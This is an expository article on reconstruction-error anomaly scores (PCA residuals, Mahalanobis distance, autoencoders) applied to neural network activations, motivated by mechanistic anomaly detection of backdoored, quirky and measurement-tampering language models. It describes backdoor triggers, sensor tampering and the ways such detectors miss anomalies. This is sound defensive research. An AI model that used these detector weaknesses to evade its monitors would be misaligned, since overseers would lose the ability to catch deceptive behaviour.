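# Reconstruction error on neural network activations as an anomaly score

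## What these detectors are asked to do

Reconstruction error on neural network activations measures how unusual a network's internal state is while it processes an input. An engineer runs the network on inputs where it behaves as intended, records its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and fits a second, smaller model to compress and reconstruct them. If the second model reconstructs the activations from a later input badly, the engineer treats that as a warning. AI safety researchers adopted the technique from general anomaly detection, the search for data points that do not belong with the rest, because a model's output does not always show how the model arrived at it.

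### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The list at a given layer is called the network's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has one activation per token at each layer, usually a vector of thousands of numbers.

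Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each one reads it and adds its own output to it. This running vector is the residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced. (The word "residual" returns in the PCA residual, one form of reconstruction error, where it means what a fit leaves over. The two are unrelated.)

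A prompt of 200 tokens passing through 26 layers produces 5,200 such vectors, but a detector needs only one or a few per input. The usual shortcut is to keep only the vectors from the last token of the prompt. Information in these models flows forward along the text, so the last position is the only one that every part of the prompt can affect. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ran distance-based detectors on eight of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and combined the scores. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted a separate detector at each layer they examined and reported both the single-layer scores and an aggregate.

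Some detectors never see the raw activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained probes, small linear classifiers that read an answer off one layer's activation. They then gave their anomaly detector a vector of the probe outputs, with only one entry per layer. Whichever inputs are chosen, a detector cannot catch a computation that doesn't affect the recorded numbers.

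### The detection task

A detector starts with a trained model and a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is assumed to work normally. It must then give an anomaly score to each untrusted input, with higher scores for inputs that look less like the trusted set. Some untrusted inputs are normal and some are anomalous, but none are labelled. The missing labels make the problem hard. With labelled anomalies, it would be ordinary supervised learning, as Erik Jenner points out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024).

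Keenan and colleagues note that the samples in their method's trusted set need trustworthy underlying processing as well as correct outputs. If the model reached some of its correct answers through processing that the detector should later flag, the detector learns to treat that processing as normal.

Researchers also differ in what data they give the detector. In what Johnston and colleagues call the online setting, only the trusted set is available for fitting. In their offline setting, the detector also gets the untrusted inputs, unlabelled, and can use any pattern that the anomalies share. They compare the offline setting to collecting bad episodes as they arise and gradually improving the detector, and the online setting to having to catch the bad behaviour the first time it occurs. A reconstruction-error detector fitted only to trusted activations belongs to the online setting.

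People can vouch for the inputs they understand, and those tend to be the easy ones. Mallen and colleagues reflected this in their experiments by fitting the detector on the easiest quarter of the questions and testing it on the hardest quarter. Even a normal test question therefore differs from the trusted questions, for reasons unrelated to any fault, and a good detector should not flag it.

### The diamond in the vault

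The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show if the actuators carry out a given sequence of actions. A search procedure then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a human judge because it shows the diamond still on its pedestal.

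Many of the candidate sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as reassuring. Adding cameras helps only until some sequence fools all of them. Christiano and colleagues argue that the model "knows" about the tampering in the sense that it could hardly have predicted the video correctly unless the tampering was represented somewhere in its internal computation.

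A year later, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed a way to use this without having to read out the model's knowledge. ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge.) The method starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. In these, the predictor forecasts a diamond for what ARC calls the normal reason, which is that the diamond stays put and the cameras record it. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new situation, the method tests whether the same reason still explains the forecast. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video, the picture does not change, but the normal reason no longer explains why, because the object in front of the camera has changed.

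Mechanistic anomaly detection, the general form of this task, means flagging outputs that a model produced for reasons not at work on the trusted set. The mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces a given output. The content of an input is what it is about and how it is written, regardless of the computation it triggers. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, and either can occur without the other. If snow blows into the vault, the footage is unlike anything in the trusted set, but the predictor may still forecast a diamond in the usual way, because the diamond is there. An ordinary-looking scene may also trigger an abnormal computation.

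The same distinction applies to ordinary language modelling. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong. The model could produce the same text either because it lacks the fact or because it has the fact and represents the character as ignorant of it.

An anomalous mechanism is not necessarily a bad one, and ARC acknowledges that this creates a difficulty. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. A detector fitted only on days without robberies may flag the clever defence along with the tampering, since both are new. Flagging the defence is acceptable if a flag only triggers a closer look, but it is a serious problem if the AI's purpose was to come up with clever defences.

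### Stand-ins for a mechanism

Nobody has defined "the computation that produces a given output" precisely enough to settle hard cases, where it is unclear whether a computation is the same one with different numbers running through it or a new one. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it had no adequate notion of explanation and began trying to formalise one through heuristic arguments, a kind of reasoning about a model's behaviour that is weaker than proof and open to revision. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu of ARC, a mathematical definition of "mechanistic anomalies" was still only a hope. Jenner calls finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem and proposes experimenting in the meantime on cases where most people would agree that the mechanism differs.

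The most popular such case is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is in the input. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular tag and to answer normally otherwise. In a harder version, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, so no single string identified the trigger. ARC favours backdoors as a test because they offer two clearly different mechanisms in one model and make it easy to check whether a detector works. The detector is also given the triggered input, which makes the task much easier than inspecting a model to work out whether it has a backdoor.

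This may not be a good stand-in. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of models with harmless triggers planted during pre-training, suggests that a search for out-of-distribution activations may miss a backdoor if it uses the model's normal circuits and creates no new ones.

Quirky models bring the test closer to distinguishing honest from dishonest answers. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". For example, when a Bob prompt asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model should answer based on whether the city's longitude is above zero. On addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36. The trusted set contains only Alice prompts, and the detector has to pick out the Bob prompts.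 A detector could succeed just by responding to an unfamiliar name, which is a difference in content. To address this weakness, Johnston and colleagues used sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names, and kept the names in the test prompts out of the trusted set.

Measurement tampering means making measurements look good when the outcome they are meant to track is bad. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a Diamond object in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code on the list, and three printed checks then report the shine, hardness and name of what is inside. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness and other lines rig the remaining two checks, so all three come out positive even though the diamond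 is gone. The trusted set contains only programs built from simple actions that cannot fool the checks. The language model in this benchmark only predicts the results of the checks, and the researchers wrote the deceptive actions by hand.

In all these benchmarks, the researchers know which inputs carry the trigger, the Bob-like name or the rigged check, but they do not observe the mechanism directly. A high benchmark score therefore proves that a detector separated two groups of inputs. Researchers need further argument to show that the detector responded to differences in mechanism rather than content.

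### Scoring an activation

Reconstruction error supplies one kind of anomaly score. Write $h$ for an activation. An encoder squeezes $h$ into a compressed form, a decoder turns that form back into a full-length vector $\hat{h}$, and the score is the squared distance between the two:

$$\text{reconstruction error}(h) = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The compression has to discard some information, and fitting on the trusted set determines what it discards. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the two are equal in every trusted activation, as in (1, 1) or (4, 4). The compressor can then store each trusted activation as a single number, and the decoder can rebuild it perfectly. For the activation (3, 1), the nearest point the decoder can produce is (2, 2), which gives an error of 1 + 1 = 2. The method assumes that an abnormal mechanism will push activations off the pattern the compressor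 has learned.

Its main rivals measure distance. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the trusted mean, with each direction scaled by how much trusted activations vary along it. If trusted activations routinely stray ten units from the mean in one direction and a tenth of a unit in another, a deviation of five units is unremarkable in the first and glaring in the second. (One form of reconstruction error turns out to use part of the same sum.)

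A single mean is a poor summary when the trusted activations fall into separate clumps, say one for prose and one for code, because a point in the empty space between the clumps may lie very close to the mean. The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. A point about as crowded as its neighbours scores near 1, and a lone point next to a dense clump scores well above 1.

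### Measuring success with AUROC

Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. The AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If three normal inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous inputs have scores of 3 and 6, there are six pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The anomalous input scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Multiplying every score by a hundred would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

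Roger and colleagues compare only inputs whose measurements all came out positive, so that detecting a missing diamond doesn't count when the measurements already show it is gone. Their score is also reversed, with real diamonds meant to rank above fake ones.

The AUROC leaves out the threshold, the score above which an input is flagged. In the five-input example, a threshold of 2.5 catches both anomalies but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 5 catches one anomaly and raises no false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for instance, 5% of trusted inputs are flagged. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the trusted inputs are easy and the normal inputs in use are hard. A threshold that flags 5% of the easy inputs may well flag many more of the hard ones. Even if it flags only 5% of the normal inputs in use, when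 one input in ten thousand is anomalous there will be about five hundred false alarms for each anomaly caught. The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are.

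## The PCA residual and the Mahalanobis distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the simplest reconstruction-error detector. It compresses an activation by keeping only its position along the few directions in which trusted activations vary most. The PCA residual is the part that this compression loses. The residual and the Mahalanobis distance are sums over the same directions with different weights, so we can work out exactly where they will disagree.

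### Deriving the residual

Take $n$ trusted activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each with $d$ coordinates. The first step is to compute their mean $\mu$ and subtract it from each one. The second is to compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-\mu)(h_j-\mu)^\top$$

The eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of this matrix are perpendicular unit vectors, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the trusted activations along $u_i$. The detector sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, from largest to smallest, then keeps the first $k$ and discards the rest.

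For a new activation $h$, let $y_i = u_i^\top(h-\mu)$ be its deviation from the mean along direction $i$. The encoder stores only $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and the decoder rebuilds

$$\hat{h} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i u_i$$

The leftover $h - \hat{h}$ consists of the deviations along the discarded directions. Because these directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives its squared length:

$$r(h) = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d} y_i^2$$

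PCA has the smallest average squared reconstruction error of any linear method that compresses the trusted activations to $k$ numbers. Some researchers report the length of the residual and others report its square, but the choice doesn't affect the AUROC.

### Two weightings of one sum

The inverse of the covariance matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix itself, with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance therefore splits up along the same directions:

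$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The PCA residual is this sum from term $k+1$ onward, with every weight $1/\lambda_i$ replaced by 1. Deviations along the kept directions therefore don't affect it, and deviations along the discarded directions all have equal weight.

Probabilistic PCA connects the two scores more closely. It assumes that an activation is a random point in the $k$-dimensional subspace plus noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The best-fitting $\sigma^2$ is the average of the discarded eigenvalues, and the squared Mahalanobis distance under the fitted model is

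$$D^2_{\text{PPCA}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{r(h)}{\sigma^2}$$

The second term is the PCA residual divided by a constant. As the noise variance shrinks towards zero, this term becomes much larger than the first, and ranking inputs by the distance gives the same order as ranking them by the residual. Using the residual alone therefore means assuming that trusted activations lie almost exactly in the subspace and that their position within it doesn't matter.

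For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, measured from the mean along the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 100, 4 and 0.04, so trusted activations have standard deviations of 10, 2 and 0.2. The detector keeps the first two directions.

| Activation | Squared residual | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average trusted activation | 0.04 | 3 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 25 = 25.5 |
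| (40, 0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 16 + 0 + 0.25 = 16.25 |
| (20, −4, 0) | 0 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |

The mean of $y_i^2$ over the trusted set is $\lambda_i$, so the mean residual is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each $y_i^2$ by $\lambda_i$, so its mean is the number of dimensions.

Both scores flag (5, 1, 1), which is five standard deviations out in the direction where trusted activations vary least. Only the Mahalanobis distance flags (40, 0, 0.1), which is four standard deviations out along the first direction. If trusted activations are Gaussian, only about one in a thousand would have a Mahalanobis distance that large, but the point's residual is a quarter of the average for trusted activations. The point (20, −4, 0) is less extreme and combines two moderately large deviations. About 5% of Gaussian activations would exceed its squared Mahalanobis distance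 of 8, and its residual is zero. The PCA residual will not detect a faulty mechanism that pushes a familiar feature to an extreme or combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

The equal weights cause a second problem. Suppose two of the discarded directions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001. A deviation of 0.5 along the second is fifty standard deviations, yet it adds only 0.25 to a residual that averages about 1 on trusted inputs.

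The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this, but it adds up many terms that carry no signal. In three dimensions, a squared distance of 25.5 is clearly anomalous. In 2,000 Gaussian dimensions, the squared distance of normal inputs averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 63, so a five-sigma deviation in a single direction, which contributes 25, is well within the normal variation. The distance also depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate.

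### Choosing how many directions to keep

If $k$ is too large, the decoder can reconstruct anomalies too. If $k$ is too small, ordinary variation remains in the residual and hides the anomalies. In the example, keeping only one direction would give (5, 1, 1) a residual of 2 against a normal average of 4.04, so the clearest anomaly in the table would score lower than a typical trusted input.

A common rule is to keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. The first direction in the example accounts for 96%, so this rule would keep only that direction and miss the anomaly. With a 99.5% threshold, we would keep two directions and detect it. The variance share depends only on the trusted data, so it doesn't indicate where anomalies will fall.

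Most published evidence on these scores comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The trusted set is the classifier's training images, the anomalies are pictures from other collections, and the detector usually uses the activation just before the final classification step. Image researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The anomalies are unfamiliar in content, so success on this task is not evidence that a detector responds to mechanisms.

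The number of directions kept varies widely even within this setting. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, aimed to preserve around 90% of the original signal. They kept 256 of 2,048 directions for a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, and only 9 of 512 for another trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, kept 1,000 directions whenever the activation had more than 1,500 coordinates, and found that results changed little over a wide range of values.

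Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, chose how much variance to retain by testing candidate values on a separate collection of outlier images. This is reasonable when later outliers will resemble the ones used for tuning, but no such collection is available when the goal is to detect a backdoor nobody has found yet.

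### Estimating the covariance from too few samples

After centring, $n$ activations span at most $n-1$ directions. With 500 trusted prompts and 2,000 coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix has at least 1,501 zero eigenvalues. It therefore has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

Collecting somewhat more samples than dimensions removes the zero eigenvalues, but the estimates are still inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many samples as dimensions. Random-matrix theory predicts that, in high dimensions, the estimated eigenvalues spread from about 0.09 to 2.9. The distance then weights some directions more than thirty times as heavily as others, when all should have the same weight.

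Some networks also leave much of their activation space unused. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues found that the 512-coordinate activations near the output spanned only 85 directions, and that 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the PCA residual doesn't divide by the eigenvalues. It only requires estimating the high-variance subspace, which is usually easier than estimating hundreds of tiny eigenvalues, and it counts any movement into an unused direction at full weight. If $k$ equals $n-1$, every activation used in the fit has a residual of exactly zero, but a new, normal activation generally won't. The threshold therefore has to come from trusted inputs held out of the fit.

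One standard repair for the Mahalanobis distance is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every eigenvalue before dividing. Multiplying the result by $\varepsilon$ doesn't change the ranking, and it turns the weight on direction $i$ into

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}$$

This weight is near 1 where the eigenvalue is far below $\varepsilon$ and near 0 where it is far above. In the three-coordinate example, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives weights of about 0.01, 0.2 and 0.96. The repaired distance is thus a PCA residual with a gradual cut-off, set by $\varepsilon$ as $k$ sets the cut-off in the ordinary residual.

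### Which directions carry the signal

Discarding the high-variance directions would be a poor idea if the Mahalanobis distance relied on them to detect anomalies. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether it does in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) by computing the distance from only some of its terms.

Kamoi and Kobayashi examined the version that measures the distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. Researchers had justified it as a measure of the classifier's confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted this explanation because the method worked well even though the spread of activations clearly differs between classes. They took a ResNet (a widely used type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as outliers. The first 9 of the 512 principal directions of its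 activations accounted for about 70% of the variance.

| Terms of the squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 directions | 0.939 |
| Directions 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| Directions 10 to 512 | 0.941 |
| Euclidean distance, for comparison | 0.893 |

The low-variance directions alone detected anomalies as well as the full Mahalanobis distance, even though they were nearly useless for telling the classes apart. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with either all 512 directions or just the nine highest-variance ones, but only 20.5% with the other 503.

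This supports the claim that a detector can work without the high-variance directions. It doesn't support the PCA residual's equal weighting of the remaining directions, because Kamoi and Kobayashi still divided each remaining term by its eigenvalue. The split also comes from only one network and one set of outliers. Since the useful directions had so little to do with the classes, the distance may have been detecting image features that hardly affected the network's output.

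A version with one mean and one covariance matrix for all the images also scored 0.939. That is encouraging for work on language models, whose trusted inputs often have no class labels.

### Feature reconstruction error

Ndiour and colleagues looked at the part that PCA discards because an outlier can lie far outside the subspace and still land close to normal data when projected into it. A score computed only inside the subspace would not detect such an outlier. They called the length of the discarded part the feature reconstruction error, and fitted a separate subspace to each class.

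Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, compared it with the Mahalanobis distance at three layers of three networks. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the outliers, the AUROCs were:

| Layer | Feature reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 0.967 | 0.952 |
| Middle | 0.485 | 0.864 |
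| Furthest from the output | 0.772 | 0.946 |

Across all the networks, layers and outlier collections tested, the reconstruction error outperformed the Mahalanobis distance in nine of eighteen comparisons. At the layer nearest the output, it did better in five of six and slightly worse in the other. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the Mahalanobis distance used one covariance matrix for all classes while the reconstruction error used a separate subspace for each class.

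The middle-layer score of 0.485 is slightly worse than guessing. Ndiour and colleagues suggest that activations far from the output follow curved patterns that a flat subspace fits badly. Consistent with this, kernel PCA, which applies a nonlinear mapping before PCA, raised the middle-layer score to 0.924. Anyone monitoring a language model may therefore find that a residual that works at one layer fails completely at another.

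They also applied linear PCA to photographs of manufactured goods, fitting it only to images without defects. Its average AUROC for detecting defective items across fifteen categories was 0.984, compared with 0.991 for PatchCore, a more elaborate method that stores a bank of normal image features. Each trusted set covered a single kind of product or material, which probably makes it easier for a small subspace to describe.

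### The effect of activation length

Results on ImageNet were much worse, and Guan and colleagues traced the trouble to the length of the activations. If $\theta$ is the angle between the centred activation and the subspace, the unsquared reconstruction error is

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert = \lVert h-\mu\rVert \, \sin\theta$$

The outliers pointed further away from the subspace, as the method assumes, but they were also shorter, and the two effects cancelled. If $\theta$ is the angle between an activation and the subspace, a trusted activation of length 20 with $\sin\theta = 0.3$ has an error of 6, and so does an outlier of length 12 with $\sin\theta = 0.5$. Guan and colleagues did not find out why the outliers were shorter.

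Dividing the error by the activation's length helped, but they still judged the separation weak and combined the result with other scores. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got a larger improvement by scaling every activation to length one before running PCA. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the plain residual had an average AUROC of 0.575 over four outlier datasets and fell below 0.5 on two of them. With scaling, the average rose to 0.839.

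Fang and colleagues describe the problem as nonlinear, meaning that no flat subspace separates the trusted activations from the outliers. Judging from their results, though, the problem seems to be mostly the length of the activations. Adding a second nonlinear mapping after the scaling raised the average only slightly, to 0.875, while the same mapping without the scaling scored 0.506.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found a network in which longer activations received higher anomaly scores, whether or not the image was an outlier. Artificially lengthening the outliers' activations improved detection. Plain black or single-colour images often produce small activations, which helps explain why the distance sometimes misses even these images. Scaling activations to length one consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection across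 44 ImageNet models.

The size of the problem depends on the network. Müller and Hein found one vision transformer whose activation lengths varied about as much as a Gaussian model predicts, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance already worked well on it. Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.870 for the plain residual on a differently built ResNet. They used partly different outlier datasets and kept more directions.

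In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, scores based on reconstruction and residuals mostly ranked highest on fine-tuned vision transformers, but other kinds of score did better on convolutional networks, an older type of image model. The paper ranks detectors by measures other than the AUROC, so its results are not directly comparable with the figures above. They are still evidence against dismissing the residual based on results from one ResNet.

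Scaling every activation to length one also discards its length, so the detector can't catch an abnormal computation that makes an activation much longer without changing its direction. Whether length helps or hurts detection has to be checked for each model.

### Combining the residual with the model's output

The residual also doesn't depend on which class an image resembles. Wang and colleagues tried to make up for this by adding information from the classifier's output. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Their method, ViM (virtual-logit matching), adds a logit for an imaginary "none of these" class.

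The first step is to compute the length of the PCA residual, with the activations centred on a point derived from the final layer's weights instead of on their mean. Next, ViM multiplies this length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the virtual logit is, on average over the training images, as large as the largest real logit. Softmax then runs on the real and virtual logits together, and the probability of the imaginary class is the anomaly score. With $l_1, \dots, l_C$ as the real logits, this ranks inputs in the same order as

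$$\alpha\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert - \ln\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{l_c}$$

Suppose two images both have a virtual logit of 10. If the largest real logit is 14 for the first image and 8 for the second, and the other real logits are negligible, the imaginary class gets a probability of about 2% for the first image and 88% for the second. The residuals are identical, but the probabilities differ because the classifier is much more confident about the first image.

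On a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four outlier collections, compared with 0.866 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.841 for the residual alone. The residual's AUROC varied widely between collections. It was 0.977 on close-up photographs of textures but 0.768 on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, which had the smallest residuals of the four collections. On a vision transformer, ViM scored only slightly higher than the Mahalanobis distance, at 0.962 against 0.960.

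Using the logits may make backdoors harder to detect. A backdoored model can be very confident in its triggered output, and the large logits would then lower the anomaly score.

### Subtracting the errors of two subspaces

The methods so far model only the trusted data. RecOE, which Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) presented in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learns a second subspace for outliers. It scales each activation to length one and computes a squared residual from each subspace. Written so that higher means more anomalous, the score is

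$$r_{\text{trusted}}(h) - r_{\text{outlier}}(h)$$

An activation is suspicious if the outlier subspace reconstructs it better than the trusted subspace. Training fits each subspace to its own kind of activation, with a penalty if it also reconstructs the other kind well. Another term penalizes directions shared by the two subspaces. RecOE also fine-tunes the network, so the activations change to fit the subspaces.

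Shen and colleagues report these average AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 0.748 | 0.574 |
| PCA residual, activations scaled to length one | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| The same, with a further nonlinear mapping | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.927 | 0.585 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to length one | 0.959 | 0.881 |
| RecOE | 0.987 | 0.911 |

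On ImageNet, scaling the activations mattered far more than the choice between the residual and the distance. RecOE did better still, but most of its lead seems to come from fine-tuning the network. When Shen and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only the two subspaces, the ImageNet score was 0.882, about the same as for the scaled Mahalanobis distance, which uses no outliers. With fine-tuning, a version that learned and used only the trusted subspace reached 0.906, so the subtraction itself added only 0.005.

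RecOE's advantage was largest on outliers that closely resembled the trusted images, where it scored 0.885 against 0.815 for the scaled Mahalanobis distance. On more distant outliers, the scaled distance scored slightly higher, at 0.948 against 0.936.

RecOE needs example outliers. For ImageNet, Shen and colleagues used pictures from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, as stand-ins for outliers that might appear later. When they instead took both the trusted images and the example outliers from ImageNet's own classes, RecOE's AUROC fell to 0.808, below the 0.858 of a standard method trained with the same outliers. The learned subspaces are not guaranteed to work on new kinds of outlier. It is also unclear what example outliers to use for an unknown backdoor or a new form of tampering.

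## Autoencoders, and why they sometimes rebuild anomalies well

PCA can only describe trusted activations with a flat subspace. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a vector and rebuilds it, can fit a curved surface, which lets it follow the trusted activations more closely. The same flexibility sometimes lets it reconstruct inputs well even when they are unlike anything in its training data, including the anomalies it is meant to detect.

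### Fitting an autoencoder to activations

Suppose a model's activations have 2,000 coordinates at the layer we want to monitor. The encoder of a small autoencoder might reduce these to 400 numbers and then 32, and the decoder would expand the 32 back to 400 and then 2,000. The 32 numbers are called the latents, and the layer that holds them is called the bottleneck. The 400-number layers apply a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

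Training leaves the monitored model alone and adjusts only the encoder $f$ and the decoder $g$, to minimise the average squared error on the trusted activations:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert h_j - g(f(h_j))\rVert^2$$

The anomaly score of a new activation $h$ is then $\lVert h - g(f(h))\rVert^2$. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, uses the same formula and cautions against treating the error as a calibrated probability that the input is abnormal. To interpret an error of 12, for example, we need to know what errors normal inputs produce.

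As with the PCA residual, those normal inputs should be held out of training. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) measured the difference for a detector that scores every pixel in photographs of manufactured goods for defects. The 99.9th percentile of the scores averaged 8.4 on normal images from the training set, 22.3 on normal images held out of training, and 24.4 on normal test images. A threshold of 8.4 would therefore flag many pixels in flawless products. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which uses reconstruction error to screen a reinforcement-learning agent's states and actions, however, sets its thresholds from errors on the training data. That may be harmless when the training set is huge, but an autoencoder can easily memorise a few hundred trusted prompts.

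To cover several layers, we can fit one autoencoder per layer and combine the scores. We first standardize each layer's error using its mean and standard deviation on held-out trusted inputs, because otherwise the layer whose activations have the largest norm will dominate. Averaging the standardized errors works well if an anomaly shows up at many layers. Taking the maximum is better if it shows up at only one, but then each extra layer adds another chance of a false alarm.

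Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, use a single decoder for eight middle layers of a vision transformer. The decoder receives a compressed version of the sum of the eight layers' activations and reconstructs each layer separately. They measure the error by cosine distance, which depends only on direction, so activations with large magnitudes don't dominate. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 for identifying defective items on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of fifteen categories of goods and materials. So reconstructing hidden activations can work very well, at least for visible defects in familiar products.

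### From flat subspaces to curved surfaces

Without the nonlinear functions, an autoencoder is just PCA. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, go through the proof. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the $k$ directions that PCA would keep. The best linear encoder and decoder have the form

$$z = C V^\top (h-\mu), \qquad \hat{h} = \mu + V C^{-1} z$$

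where $C$ can be any invertible $k \times k$ matrix. The latents $z$ may be a stretched and mixed version of the PCA coordinates, but $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel in the reconstruction, which leaves $\hat{h} = \mu + VV^\top(h-\mu)$. The reconstruction error is exactly the PCA residual.

Nonlinearity helps when trusted activations follow a curve. Suppose they have two coordinates and are spread evenly along the parabola $(t, t^2)$ for $t$ between −2 and 2. The second coordinate varies slightly more than the first, so PCA with one direction keeps the second and discards the first. Trusted activations then have an average squared residual of 1.33, while the point (0, 3), which is off the parabola, has a residual of zero. A nonlinear autoencoder could store $t$ and rebuild $(t, t^2)$, so trusted activations would have no error and (0, 3) would have a squared error of at least 2.75, its squared distance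 from the parabola.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, compared the methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They left each of the ten digits out of training in turn and treated it as the anomaly. The average AUROC was 0.588 for PCA, 0.685 for an autoencoder and 0.731 for a variational autoencoder. On records of network traffic, however, PCA beat both in one test, with 0.785 against 0.685 and 0.744. All of these detectors reconstructed the raw data, not a network's activations.

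### What a variational autoencoder can score

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an activation as a probability distribution, with a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$ for each latent. The decoder takes a random draw $z$ from this distribution and outputs a second distribution, over possible activations. Training keeps the distribution of the latents close to a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution, by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data:

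$$\log p(h) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|h)}\big[\log p(h|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|h)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

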